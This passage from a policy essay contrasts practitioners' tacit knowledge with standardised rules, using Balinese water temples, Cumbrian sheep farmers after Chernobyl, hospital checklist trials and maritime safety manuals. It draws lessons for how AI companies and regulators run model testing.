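| Different dates | 100 − *p* | 100 − *p* |

The upstream farmer always prefers that they plant on the same date. The downstream farmer prefers this only if she would lose more to pests than to the water shortage, that is, if *p* is greater than *w*. Suppose a full harvest is 100 sacks, and she would lose 30 to pests or 40 to the shortage. She will plant on a different date and harvest 70 sacks instead of 60, and pests will cut his harvest to 70 as well. If he sends her enough water to reduce her loss to 25 sacks, and this reduces his own harvest by 5, they can plant together and harvest 75 and 95. So although he could keep all the water he wants, he has a reason to share it, because he would lose more to pests if he didn't.

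On a real river with many groups of farmers, the hard part is deciding how many of them should plant at the same time. If too many do, the water runs out, and if too few do, the pests move to neighboring fields. The temple network set the number for each valley.

In the 1970s the Indonesian government brought Bali the Green Revolution, an international effort to raise harvests with new crop varieties, fertilizer and pesticides. Officials urged farmers to plant the new rice as often as they could instead of waiting for the temples' dates. Farmers who did so could hope for more crops a year, but neighbors' schedules drifted apart. Water ran short unpredictably, and pests could usually find rice somewhere. By the 1980s Bali's harvests were falling while Indonesia's population grew, according to the Santa Fe Institute, a research center with which Lansing is affiliated. He suspected the disruption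 of the temple system was to blame.

Lansing told development officials that the temple rituals managed the ecology successfully, but the officials persisted with their plan. The US National Science Foundation, which funded his research, reports in *SBE Nuggets* that he and the ecologist James Kremer began to simulate rice farming on a computer in 1987. They used historical rainfall data to calculate the effects of different ways of managing the crops. In the simulation, the temple system was far more effective than the government's policy.

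The simulation also suggested how the temple system could have arisen without a designer. Lansing and Kremer let each simulated group of farmers copy the schedule of whichever neighbor had the best harvest. Networks much like the real temple system formed by themselves, and Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute that it was "almost impossible" to prevent this.

A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, and harvests can fall for other reasons. Some social scientists also doubted that the temples had managed the ecology at all. But the rice program was in effect an unplanned experiment. It took scheduling away from the temples, and the pest and water problems that followed are what the model would predict.

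The simulation persuaded officials after Lansing's description of the rituals had failed to. *Ritual as Feedback in Bali* recounts that officials at the Asian Development Bank remained skeptical until Lansing and Kremer built their model, and that Indonesian officials eventually came to support the temples. Harry Collins would probably call the farmers' knowledge collective, because it belonged to the whole network. Lansing and Kremer helped to save this practical knowledge by making it legible. They put enough of it into numbers for an outsider to check, which gave the officials a reason to stop overriding it.

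### Sheep on the Cumbrian hills

In late April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. About a week later, thunderstorms washed radioactive cesium onto the hills of Britain. The government first told the public there was no risk. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on May 13 officials found 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram in lamb from Cumbria, in northwest England. The limit was 1,000. On June 20 the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

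The ministry chose three weeks because lambs excrete cesium quickly, and the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. At that rate, a lamb at 1,500 would drop below the limit of 1,000 in about a week, and even a lamb at 3,300 would drop below it in three weeks (1,000 × 2^(21/12) ≈ 3,360). But the level falls this fast only if the lamb stops eating cesium. The ministry's scientists expected that it would, because they believed the soil would bind the cesium and keep it out of the new grass.

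The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the hill farmers, explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that the scientists' belief came from studies of alkaline clay, which binds cesium chemically. Cesium stays mobile in the hills' acid, peaty soil, so plants took it up through their roots and the lambs ate it again. In July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, and the last of them ended only in June 2012.

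Farmers could not have corrected the mistake about soil chemistry, but other scientists might have. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had understood the problem and informed the government at the time, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. If so, the advisers ignored explicit knowledge, not tacit knowledge.

The officials' mistakes about sheep were different because the farmers knew better. The ministry's experts advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farmers knew that valley grass was scarce, and one said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days," which would also damage the next year's breeding. Another official expected cesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw. A farmer told Wynne that he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

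Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds cesium, on the ground would help. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it and measured the animals at intervals. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition in pens, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

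Farmers passed on this unwritten expertise by word of mouth and apprenticeship. They used it for much subtler decisions than whether to fence in a sheep, such as which day to sell a lamb. That choice depended on price trends, the state of the pasture, the spread of disease, the condition of the ewes and the farmer's need for cash. The new rules required at least five days' notice of a sale.

Wynne relied on interviews with people who had good reason to be angry, and he plainly sympathizes with them. But it is a matter of record that a ban meant to last three weeks lasted 26 years. Of the four ways to discard tacit knowledge, this was mainly omission. The farmers kept their skill, but the decision-makers had no access to it and did not ask the farmers about it.

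The farmers were less reliable about radiation. Many suspected that the cesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex with a long history of secrecy. Scientists answered that the ratio of two forms of cesium showed it came from Chernobyl, not Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers were right to distrust the scientists' certainty and partly right about the source, but only measurements could establish how much of the cesium came from Sellafield.

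Farmers also came to value the measurements. From August 1986 they could sell sheep after an official had checked each one with a radiation counter. The official marked any sheep that failed with paint. Farmers could still sell marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter them until they passed. Prices for marked sheep collapsed, and some lowland farmers bought them cheaply and sold them at a profit once the cesium had gone. But according to Nisbet, hill farmers appreciated that the tests kept shoppers confident in their lamb. Distant shoppers could not judge a hill farmer's skill, but they could rely on a test that every sheep had to pass. Farmers helped the monitoring teams, discussed the readings with them, and came to trust scientists from a local research institute who were open about what they didn't know. When experts proposed alternatives in 1997, farmers and other interested groups rejected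 them, and the testing continued.

The Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from the ministry, says that European experts had recommended the 1,000-becquerel limit in 1986. The limit suited the emergency, but officials kept it for decades without asking whether it still matched the danger. When the agency finally estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of this lamb, the highest figure was 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level for long-term exposure. The agency then lifted the controls.

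### The case for simplifying

The economist Paul Seabright's review of Scott (1999), in the London Review of Books, begins with a counterexample. In the early 1970s a wealthy couple with no winemaking experience bought a vineyard in southern France. They hired two professors, who told them that theory favored the site and that great wine did not require a mysterious tradition. The couple followed their advice, and critics soon compared the wine to the finest in Bordeaux. Seabright finds that people who hear the beginning of this story never expect it to end well. He thinks Scott's book exploits the same bias, because readers enjoy watching planners fail and forget how often textbook knowledge succeeds.

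One vineyard proves very little, but Scott's examples are also weak evidence, because he set out to explain failures and so cannot show how often simplification fails. Seabright also objects that Scott uses "fail" in two senses: that a plan delivered less than its keenest supporters hoped, as almost every plan does, or that the world would have been better off without it. Soviet collectivization clearly failed in the second sense, but Seabright calls Scott "coy" about whether German forestry did. The spruce plantations replaced forests that overcutting had already degraded, so they might have produced more timber than the old woods even after a decline of 20 or 30 percent.

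Judged by that standard, the Green Revolution was a great success. From the 1960s, governments in Asia and Latin America distributed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, along with the fertilizer and irrigation they needed. This highly standardized farming, with the same few varieties growing across whole countries, saved millions of people from hunger. Seabright similarly argues that infant mortality fell dramatically because modern hygiene displaced folk practices, some of them deadly, such as cutting a newborn's umbilical cord with a dirty sickle.

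The Green Revolution fed much of Asia but also disrupted Bali's water temples, which helps show where good simplification ends and bad begins. A better rice plant will yield more in most fields that have enough water and fertilizer, so breeders can develop it at a central station. The right day to flood a terrace depends on what the neighbors upstream are doing, which a central office can't easily know. The government could have given Balinese farmers the new seeds and let the temples keep setting the flooding schedule.

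Scott would probably accept much of this. He calls the discovery of the main chemical nutrients in soil a brilliant advance with usually beneficial results, but objects to treating it as the answer to every fertility problem. He also admits that traditional farmers lacked microscopes and scientific plant breeding, and that they could ruin their land too.

Scott has less to say about people who would happily give up relying on metis. People often develop practical skill because their lives are precarious, and they may want more security rather than more skill. A farming family that can read the sky well enough to eat in most years may still hope that its children will earn a salary. In Cumbria, many children of the affected farmers became joiners, electricians or chefs. The restrictions had made hill farming harder, so this is imperfect evidence of what they would otherwise have chosen. But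 a skill doesn't need rescuing if it dies out because people have found a better way to live. A researcher who reads hundreds of transcripts to find out whether an AI model was really trying might be delighted to have a reliable program do it for her.

### From farmers to AI companies

The worst disasters Scott describes required an authoritarian state and a society that could not resist it. Indonesia in the 1970s was a dictatorship, and German peasants around 1800 had little say in how their rulers used the forests. Britain in 1986 had elections, a free press and a farmers' union, yet its officials still ignored the farmers. But those institutions limited the damage. The union won compensation, and the government let farmers sell marked sheep before their flocks starved. This fits Scott's view that ambitious planners can achieve useful reforms when they have to negotiate with organized citizens.

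Large AI companies are in a much stronger position than these farmers. They can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they employ many of the leading experts on their own models. The British officials could dismiss the farmers because the farmers had no credentials. An AI regulator is more likely to defer too much to a company than to ignore what the company's staff know.

The companies also have less to lose from their own mistakes. A Balinese farmer who plants at the wrong time loses her harvest, so she has a strong reason to get the date right, and others have a reason to trust her. If an AI company wrongly decides that a model is safe, most of the harm may fall on strangers. A company that asks a regulator to trust its staff's unwritten judgment therefore deserves more suspicion than the farmers did.

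The researcher who distrusts a test score is more like the farmers than her employer is, because her managers decide what goes on the form and can release the model over her objections. Large companies simplify as readily as states do, and the only difference Scott draws is that "for capitalists, simplification must pay." If reading transcripts is slow and a score costs little, a company may settle for the score even when no law requires it.

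The ministry's mistake about soil could easily recur with AI. Its scientists took a result from clay and applied it to peat without checking that it still held. A company that sets a limit on a hacking test by studying last year's models makes the same mistake if this year's model fails in different ways. In Cumbria, officials could have learned a lot in an afternoon by talking to a peat ecologist and a sheep farmer. An AI regulator could similarly talk to the people who run the tests.

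The German forests are a harder case, because nobody in 1800 could have told the foresters what spruce would do to the soil. But the foresters could have left some mixed forest standing for comparison, and perhaps noticed sooner if the new stands did worse. Similarly, an AI company could keep paying a few people to examine its models without a form to fill in, even in years when the standard tests seem to be working.

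## Medical checklists: similar lists, different results

A hospital checklist breaks a procedure into a few steps that a nurse can tick and a distant official can count. If standard forms drive out skill, checklists should too, and hospitals have tested them on far more cases than forestry or rice farming can offer. Two lists, one for catheter infections and one for surgery, had striking first results. When governments then promoted them across England and Ontario, any benefit from the lists themselves was hard to detect.

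### Catheters in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that a doctor threads into a large vein, with its tip near the heart. Intensive care units use it to deliver drugs and fluids, but bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. The resulting infections may have killed up to 28,000 intensive-care patients a year in the United States in the early 2000s.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports an effort to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The researchers chose five practices that American health authorities already recommended: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the large vein in the groin, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Each unit kept the supplies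 on one cart and used a checklist when inserting a catheter. Except in emergencies, staff were supposed to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

The researchers counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 before the program to 1.4 about a year and a half after it began. The median, the rate of the unit in the middle of the ranking, fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The median can be zero even when infections still occur, because a typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. At a true rate of 1.4, such a unit would expect 0.7 infections in that time and would have none in about half of all quarters (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5).

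The study had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the program, mostly because they had started it immediately. The units with complete figures improved at least as much, so the missing data probably didn't create the result. More seriously, nobody watched doctors insert the catheters, so the researchers didn't know how often doctors followed the list. Supplies also changed. At the start, 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 64 percent stocked it on the carts. Some of the improvement may have come from having a better antiseptic within reach, and Pronovost and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the program contributed.

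Later research with comparison groups suggests that the program as a whole worked. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomized trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the program improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region, which found that deaths in the hospital fell more in Michigan, although deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

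### The English copy

In April 2009 a British government body, the National Patient Safety Agency, began a two-year program called Matching Michigan. Nearly every intensive care unit in England took part, including 196 for adults. The units joined in four groups at different times, which allowed a rough comparison between those that had joined and those still waiting. The average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 in the first group to 1.48 across all four groups by the end, close to Michigan's 1.4.

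However, the waiting units had improved just as quickly. Each new group started at about the infection rate the previous group had reached, and infections did not fall any faster after staff attended the training. Infections that patients had caught before intensive care also fell at the same pace, though the program did not target them. English hospitals were getting better at preventing catheter infections, but the evaluators could not confidently credit the program with the improvement.

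The comparison may understate the program's effect, because the program may also have helped the waiting units. They could read its advice online, and some may have worked harder because they knew their turn was coming.

The infection counts were also imperfect. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later paper on national monitoring, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. Outside reviewers who checked records from 17 units agreed with the local classification 94 percent of the time. But some of these units tested about eight times as many blood samples per patient as others, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections.

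### What came with the Michigan list

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) argue in *Explaining Michigan* that the simple checklist popularly credited with Michigan's success was one part of a much larger social effort. Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, who had led the program, developed this explanation afterward with three social scientists. None of the five had studied the units systematically while the program was running, so their explanation is a well-informed guess. Pronovost and Goeschel also had an interest in the program's reputation.

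By their account, the program turned the units into a community whose members cared what the others thought. Hundreds of staff joined weekly conference calls at the start, and up to 500 attended overnight workshops every six months. Over time, participants took over most of the agenda and told each other how they had dealt with colleagues who refused to cooperate. At the workshops they heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw that some units had far fewer infections than others. Many doctors had regarded these infections as a normal part of intensive care, a view that the story and the figures made hard to defend.

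The leaders required the five practices but let each unit write its own checklist. Every unit received its infection rate alongside anonymous figures for the whole group, and many posted their own rates on a staff noticeboard. If a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive.

The most radical change was that a nurse watched each insertion, recorded whether the doctor followed the list, and was expected to stop him if he didn't. Some nurses said they did not want their "heads bitten off," so the leaders told them to telephone for help if a doctor insisted on carrying on. No nurse ever did, but some threatened to, and this was very effective. A few doctors telephoned to complain that the program was stirring up revolution among the nurses.

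The written plan left out much of this. The Michigan leaders worked out the telephone threat, the participant-led workshops and the pressure on chief executives as they went along. Harry Collins would probably call what they learned relational tacit knowledge, since they could describe it once social scientists asked them to. Their description came out in 2011, the year the English program ended. They had advised the English team and shared their materials, but much of what they knew about running such a program had not yet been written down. Dixon-Woods and colleagues warn that people who copy only a program's visible parts risk making the same mistake as the Pacific islanders who, in a story by the physicist Richard Feynman, built imitation runways and waited for cargo planes to land.

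### How English units received it

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English intensive care units, 17 of which were in Matching Michigan, and interviewed 98 staff. In one unit, staff thought the program had transformed their care. Five units used it to strengthen work they had already begun. The other eleven started collecting infection data but otherwise changed little.

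The English list contained almost nothing new. The health department had made the same practices official policy in 2007. It had promoted them heavily since then, in a campaign against hospital infections that many staff found harsh. One senior doctor said the only difference he could see was having to wear a hat. In another unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan."

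The program also lacked the community that Michigan's program had. Each group of units attended two training days, one on collecting data and one on the practices themselves, and did not meet again. The organizers dropped the conference calls because so few people joined. Only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them.

Only eight of the 17 understood that they were supposed to use the checklist while a doctor inserted the catheter. Others treated it as an audit form to fill in afterward, and just two used it as intended every time. A senior nurse said that when hospital executives emailed to ask why the data was late, "you go back to just tick boxing." She said her colleagues had completely lost interest in how doctors inserted the catheters. This comes close to diversion, though it is one nurse's account.

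Staff who merely ticked the boxes could still give good care. The observers saw mostly good hygiene during insertions, even in the two units outside the program. Many staff had learned the five practices from earlier campaigns or from colleagues, and kept following them whatever they thought of the form. A low infection rate was therefore weak evidence that a unit had taken the program seriously.

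In the unit that changed most, staff didn't think they had a problem until they counted their infections. A young consultant (a senior specialist in Britain) then asked experienced nurses to watch every insertion and interrupt if they saw a mistake. He and the other consultants let the nurses watch them too, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. Infections there fell to zero. This was only one unit, and the program's clinical lead, Julian Bion, co-authored the study, but the consultant's approach closely resembled what the Michigan leaders had encouraged.

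### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms aloud who the patient is and which operation they are about to perform. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the list with patients who had it afterward, more than 7,600 in all. Complications fell from 11 percent of patients to 7 percent, and deaths from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

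The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the list could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's health service began a national program within weeks. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them soon did.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, it compared operations in three-month periods before and after the hospital adopted a list. It skipped the three months immediately before and after adoption, so that the weeks when staff were still learning did not count. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

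| Program | Who took part | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2004–05 | 103 intensive care units | The same units earlier, where they had data | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days: 7.7 to 1.4 |
| Matching Michigan, 2009–11 | 196 adult intensive care units | Units waiting to join | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days: 3.7 to 1.48, but no faster than in waiting units |
| WHO surgical checklist, 2007–08 | 8 hospitals, more than 7,600 patients | The same hospitals earlier | Deaths: 1.5% to 0.8% |
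| Ontario, 2008–10 | 101 hospitals, about 216,000 operations | The same hospitals earlier | Deaths: 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |

### Why the results differ

The first studies may have overestimated the benefit. One common reason is regression to the mean. A hospital that starts a program after an unusually bad few months will probably improve anyway. This is unlikely to explain much of the Michigan result, because units with 85 percent of the state's intensive-care beds took part, and their lucky and unlucky spells should roughly cancel out. It is a more serious concern for the single English unit that improved so much, because its staff acted after seeing a high rate, and rates in one unit vary a lot.

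Infections were also falling without any program. American rates had been dropping since about 1990, and England had less room to improve because it started at about half of Michigan's rate. But a decades-long trend cannot easily explain Michigan's drop of about 38 percent in the first three months, after adjusting for the type of hospital. Results from Spain also suggest that a program can reduce infections beyond the existing trend. A Spanish program in 192 intensive care units halved the risk of catheter infection in 18 months, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*. In the Spanish region that the paper covers, infections from catheters in smaller veins rose on ordinary wards while infections in intensive care fell. In England, by contrast, infections had fallen both inside and outside intensive care. The comparison is rough because the Spanish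 wards used different catheters from the intensive care units.

The surgical results are harder to reconcile. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and the staff in their eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, which can make people more careful. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. In Ontario, complications fell significantly in six hospitals and rose significantly in three. If only the six had published their results, surgeons elsewhere would have read about the improvements but not the increases in complications.

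The Ontario study was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues saw, but it could have missed a smaller benefit. Its margin of error runs from 20 percent lower odds of death to 3 percent higher. The drop it measured would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations. If real, that would be well worth a few minutes of a surgical team's time. The lower risk of Ontario's patients doesn't explain the gap between the studies either. About 60 percent of them went home the same day and a fifth had eye procedures, but among those who stayed in the hospital, the death rate started at 1.71 percent, close to the 1.5 percent in the WHO study, and only fell to 1.58 percent.

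Perhaps many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing what the boxes described. Hospitals reported using the list in 92 percent of operations in the first three months of reporting and in at least 98 percent after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports the doubts of Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety expert who wrote an editorial to accompany the study. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die, while those whose teams completed only part of it did no better than before. But a team rushing to save a dying patient may well skip the form, and Urbach and colleagues, who describe the Dutch result, suspect that much of the difference comes from which patients got the full list.

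Ontario also did not require formal team training. In most of the other studies that found large benefits, the list came with extensive training or covered much more of the patient's care. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals told the researchers they had used some kind of educational program or special effort. Hospitals that adopted the list early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that waited.

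People who had helped introduce the list in Canada attacked the study's method and conclusions in a reply that Longwoods published. They worried that the study would harm patients. One had crossed the country many times to help hospitals adopt the list, and two had led the Toronto part of the WHO study, so they knew the work well but had a stake in it.

Outcomes improved in the original eight hospitals even though teams did not complete every item. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a continuing debate about whether lives were saved by the list itself or by the change of culture that came with it. Neither Haynes's study nor Urbach's can settle this, because neither compared hospitals that got only the list with hospitals that also got the training.

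### Memory, rank and skill

The five items on the catheter list cover things that every doctor in the unit already knows but may forget or skip at the end of a long shift. The list leaves out the skilled part of the work, such as how to find the vein or what it feels like when the needle goes in wrong. Doctors still learn this from other doctors and need it for every patient, so the list does not replace their skill.

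They may also skip them because somebody senior does. A junior doctor in England told the researchers about putting in catheters with only gloves for protection, because a consultant did it that way and would not allow any other. Practical knowledge usually spreads this way, and so did this dangerous habit. Scott's harbor pilots and Balinese farmers would have found out fairly soon if their methods were bad, but a consultant who skips the gown may never connect it with an infection that shows up days later in one patient out of many.

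A written list gives the people around a doctor something to cite when they speak up. In Michigan, the evidence behind the five practices was so strong that nurses felt safer speaking up. But a list could not protect nurses by itself. A nurse in England said that she and her colleagues could order junior doctors to put on a gown and mask because the lead consultant was passionate about the program and gave the same orders. Where the consultants were unconvinced, the program tended to stall.

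The hypothetical AI researcher who doubts her model's score is in a similar position to these nurses. Her company could add a line to the reporting form that asks whether the tester believes the result. This would take almost no effort and would catch some doubts that otherwise go unrecorded. But if nobody has to act on a "no," she will probably learn to write "yes." The Michigan leaders let nurses stop a procedure and gave them somebody to call if a doctor ignored them. A company could likewise let a tester hold up a release until someone had rerun the test. Copying the five practices would be harder, because few steps in AI testing have such strong evidence behind them.

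None of the four studies measured whether doctors lost any skill. The researchers counted infections, complications and deaths, and followed each hospital for two years at most, whereas the damage to German spruce forests took generations to appear. A surgeon who has always worked with a checklist might be worse at noticing a problem that isn't on it, and this would not show up in these figures. The studies are much better evidence about how to introduce a list. It often became part of the work when staff adapted it themselves, saw their own results and had the backing of senior colleagues, but many staff filled it in afterward if it was just one more government order.

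## Ships: safety manuals and seamanship

For almost thirty years, shipping companies have worked under a rule much like the new state laws on frontier AI. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires each company to write and follow its own safety procedures, and auditors check that it does. The code is short, but one Norwegian captain's safety manual grew so thick that he no longer knew how many pages it had. Seafarers complain that the paperwork is pushing out seamanship, their word for the skill, experience and common sense of a good sailor.

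### What the code requires

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The judge who led the inquiry described the management failures behind the disaster as "the disease of sloppiness," according to *Safety management and safety culture* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping. IMO adopted its safety management code in 1993. Another ferry, the Estonia, sank the following year, adding to the pressure for action. The code became mandatory in 1998 and covered almost all international shipping by 2002.

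IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* sets out principles and leaves the details to each company because, according to its preamble, no two shipping companies are the same. The company must have a safety policy, procedures for important operations, clear lines of authority between ship and shore, emergency drills, and a way to report and investigate accidents. It must audit itself at least once a year and name someone ashore who can go directly to top management. The code protects judgment by giving the captain "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and by letting the company keep its documents in whatever form it finds most effective.

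The government whose flag a ship flies must certify both the company and the ship, or authorize another organization to do it. Certificates last up to five years, but the company must be checked every year and the ship at least once before its certificate expires. Norway delegated much of this work to five private firms, which also sold shipping companies advice on writing their safety systems.

### How a short code produced thick manuals

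In her doctoral thesis on Norwegian coastal shipping, *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion*, Størkersen (2018) blames the audits. She and her coworkers visited ships and interviewed 83 people, including officials, managers and crews. She found that auditors checked whether a safety system existed and whether the crew used it, but not whether its contents were good.

The code defines a breach as a situation in which "objective evidence" shows that someone has not met a requirement, and an auditor must be able to verify that evidence. An auditor can easily verify a completed form but has nothing to verify when a captain looks at the sky and takes a longer route. A company that wants to pass its audit therefore has a reason to write a procedure for every task and record each time someone follows it.

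Many companies could not write such a system themselves. In the passenger companies that Størkersen and her colleagues studied, the safety department was usually one person with a tight budget. Companies bought standard systems that were easy to audit but too complex for a small coastal vessel. Consultants had little reason to keep them simple, since a generic system is easier to sell to the next client. The captain who lost count of his pages had started with a consultant who also wanted a small, clear manual, and their first version had 43 pages.

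Størkersen concludes that the code's sections on documentation and verification overwhelmed its main purpose, much as Michael Power's work on auditing would predict. Some officials saw this happening, and one described a captain on a four-person ferry who had to keep going below to do paperwork and coming back up to navigate. Officials liked being able to use an audit to tell a company which parts of its system it could drop, so an auditor who is free to give advice can make a manual shorter.

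But leaving the details to companies also has a drawback. Another official recalled that fishermen were falling into the sea and could not climb back on board. He asked why the owners didn't install ladders and was told that no rule required them. A one-sentence prescriptive rule, which specifies exactly what to do, would have solved this problem.

Frontier AI developers employ many specialists and probably won't need to buy a ready-made safety framework, but they will have to satisfy several governments at once. Ships are in a similar position. Infomarine's *Less is more* reports that many different parties inspect them, and each wants written proof that the ship's safety systems are in place.

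### What the officers feared losing

The anthropologist Fabienne Knudsen sailed on four voyages and interviewed more than 100 Danish and Filipino seafarers for two research projects. *Sømandskab* (Danish for "seamanship"; Knudsen, 2005) draws mainly on the middle-aged and older Danish officers, who cared most about the subject. Most of them welcomed protective equipment and better information about dangerous chemicals, but they objected to checklists and written risk assessments, which they thought made ships less safe.

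One officer told Knudsen that a good sailor is 80 percent common sense, 10 percent knowledge and 10 percent laziness. By laziness he meant tying down a drum properly the first time, so that nobody has to go out and do it again in a storm. Knudsen explains the officers' anger with a theory of skill by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Beginners follow fixed rules whatever the situation, while experts recognize a whole situation from experience and often know what to do without consulting a rule. Officers with decades at sea felt that the checklists turned them back into beginners.

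The safety system covers a sailor's harness and helmet, but a captain gave her an example of what the forms miss. A sailor's wife is about to leave him, he is getting over the flu, and he should have gone home a month ago. The captain can tell that this man is more likely to have an accident, but isn't sure what to do about it. When he asks someone to climb the mast, he tells them they are free to refuse.

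Knudsen thinks the way inspectors check the rules does more damage than the rules themselves, because paperwork is much easier to check than how someone supervises a crew. Several officers admitted with regret that they cheated by doing the work first and filling in perhaps three days of checklists later. The rules on rest allowed a 14-hour working day, but several officers had worked more than 30 hours. A captain whose records showed this risked a large personal fine, and many captains feared losing their jobs if they stopped work to let the crew sleep. Falsifying the records was the easiest way to avoid both, and an official who read them would think the crew had rested.

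This is gaming, and officers had little reason to invent stories of their own cheating. Their broader complaint about seamanship is harder to judge. Norwegian SciTech News' *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment* (2020) says that opposing rules written on land is almost part of a seafarer's identity, so some would probably have resented any manual. The captain who liked the paperwork most had enough crew and a quiet route, which suggests that many of the others mainly lacked time. Knudsen also warns against glorifying seamanship, because many accidents happen during routine tasks. Nævestad, Størkersen and Phillips (2018) note that several accident investigations in Norway's coastal cargo trade identified crews' informal departures from written procedures as an important contributing cause.

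### A warning on the railway

Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen (2014), in *When safety science meets the practitioners*, argue that general theories of safety management can push aside what practitioners know about their own ships and trains. For the shipping case, they drew on interviews with about 80 seafarers and 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. They analyzed only the interviews that dealt directly with the subject, so the study cannot show how common the complaints were. The consequences are clearer in their other case, the Norwegian railways.

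For most of the twentieth century, the head of the railway's safety office reported directly to its managing director. The office's expertise was in signals, track and a complicated set of traffic rules that had grown out of experience and past accidents. In 1993 the railway appointed a director of health, safety and environment, and the head of the safety office dropped two levels. A new regulator, which initially hired only two people with a background in railway safety, began to audit management systems.

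The head of the traffic safety office was worried about the Røros line, which had no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal. He warned senior managers in two meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997, but they did not act. In January 2000, two trains collided on the line at Åsta, killing 19 people. An automatic system might have prevented the crash.

Almklov and colleagues suggest that managers might have listened to him if he had kept his old position. The public commission that investigated the crash drew almost the opposite lesson, blaming the railway for failing to adopt modern safety management, which would have required managers to analyze and follow up known dangers. Both explanations could be right. He had put his knowledge in a memo, so it was not tacit, but he had lost his access to the person who could act on it.

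The railway case also suggests that detailed rules don't always conflict with practical knowledge. The old experts defended the detailed rules against reformers who wanted general principles. In 2000 the railway set out to rewrite its traffic rules from an abstract analysis of risk, but the project group found that it couldn't trust the result. The group went back to the existing rules and its members' knowledge of railways, and used risk analysis to check for dangers that the changes might create. Risk analysis also proved useful in planning new stations, and led the railway to change the layout of some of them.

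### Fewer injuries, more accidents

In *One size fits all?*, Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik (2016) tried to explain why Norway's accident records show injuries on passenger ships falling considerably after 2000 while groundings, collisions and other ship accidents increased. The two trends can differ because most injuries are unrelated to ship accidents. Of the 2,704 injuries between 2000 and 2014, only 281 were related to ship accidents, and 15 happened on the bridge during navigation.

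The researchers interviewed 47 officials, managers and crew members and concluded that the code had helped on deck but not on the bridge. Simple routines suit jobs such as mooring and maintenance, where people crush their fingers or fall. Crews generally liked the rules on protective equipment, rest and emergency training. One man with 17 years at his company remembered having no emergency training when he was young.

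Under the manual, navigators on the bridge had to concentrate completely on sailing and stay off the phone in difficult waters. They agreed with this rule but couldn't follow it, because they also had to fill in logs, answer emails and find replacements for sick colleagues, often while the ship was moving. This is diversion, because the other work took attention away from sailing, where a mistake was most likely to sink the ship.

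The interviews make this explanation plausible, but they don't prove it. Nobody asked the crews about the two kinds of accident separately, so the researchers made the connection themselves. Norwegian counties also gave ferry contracts to the cheapest acceptable bidder and usually fined companies for running late. Small crews and tight timetables could have caused more groundings even without the safety manuals.

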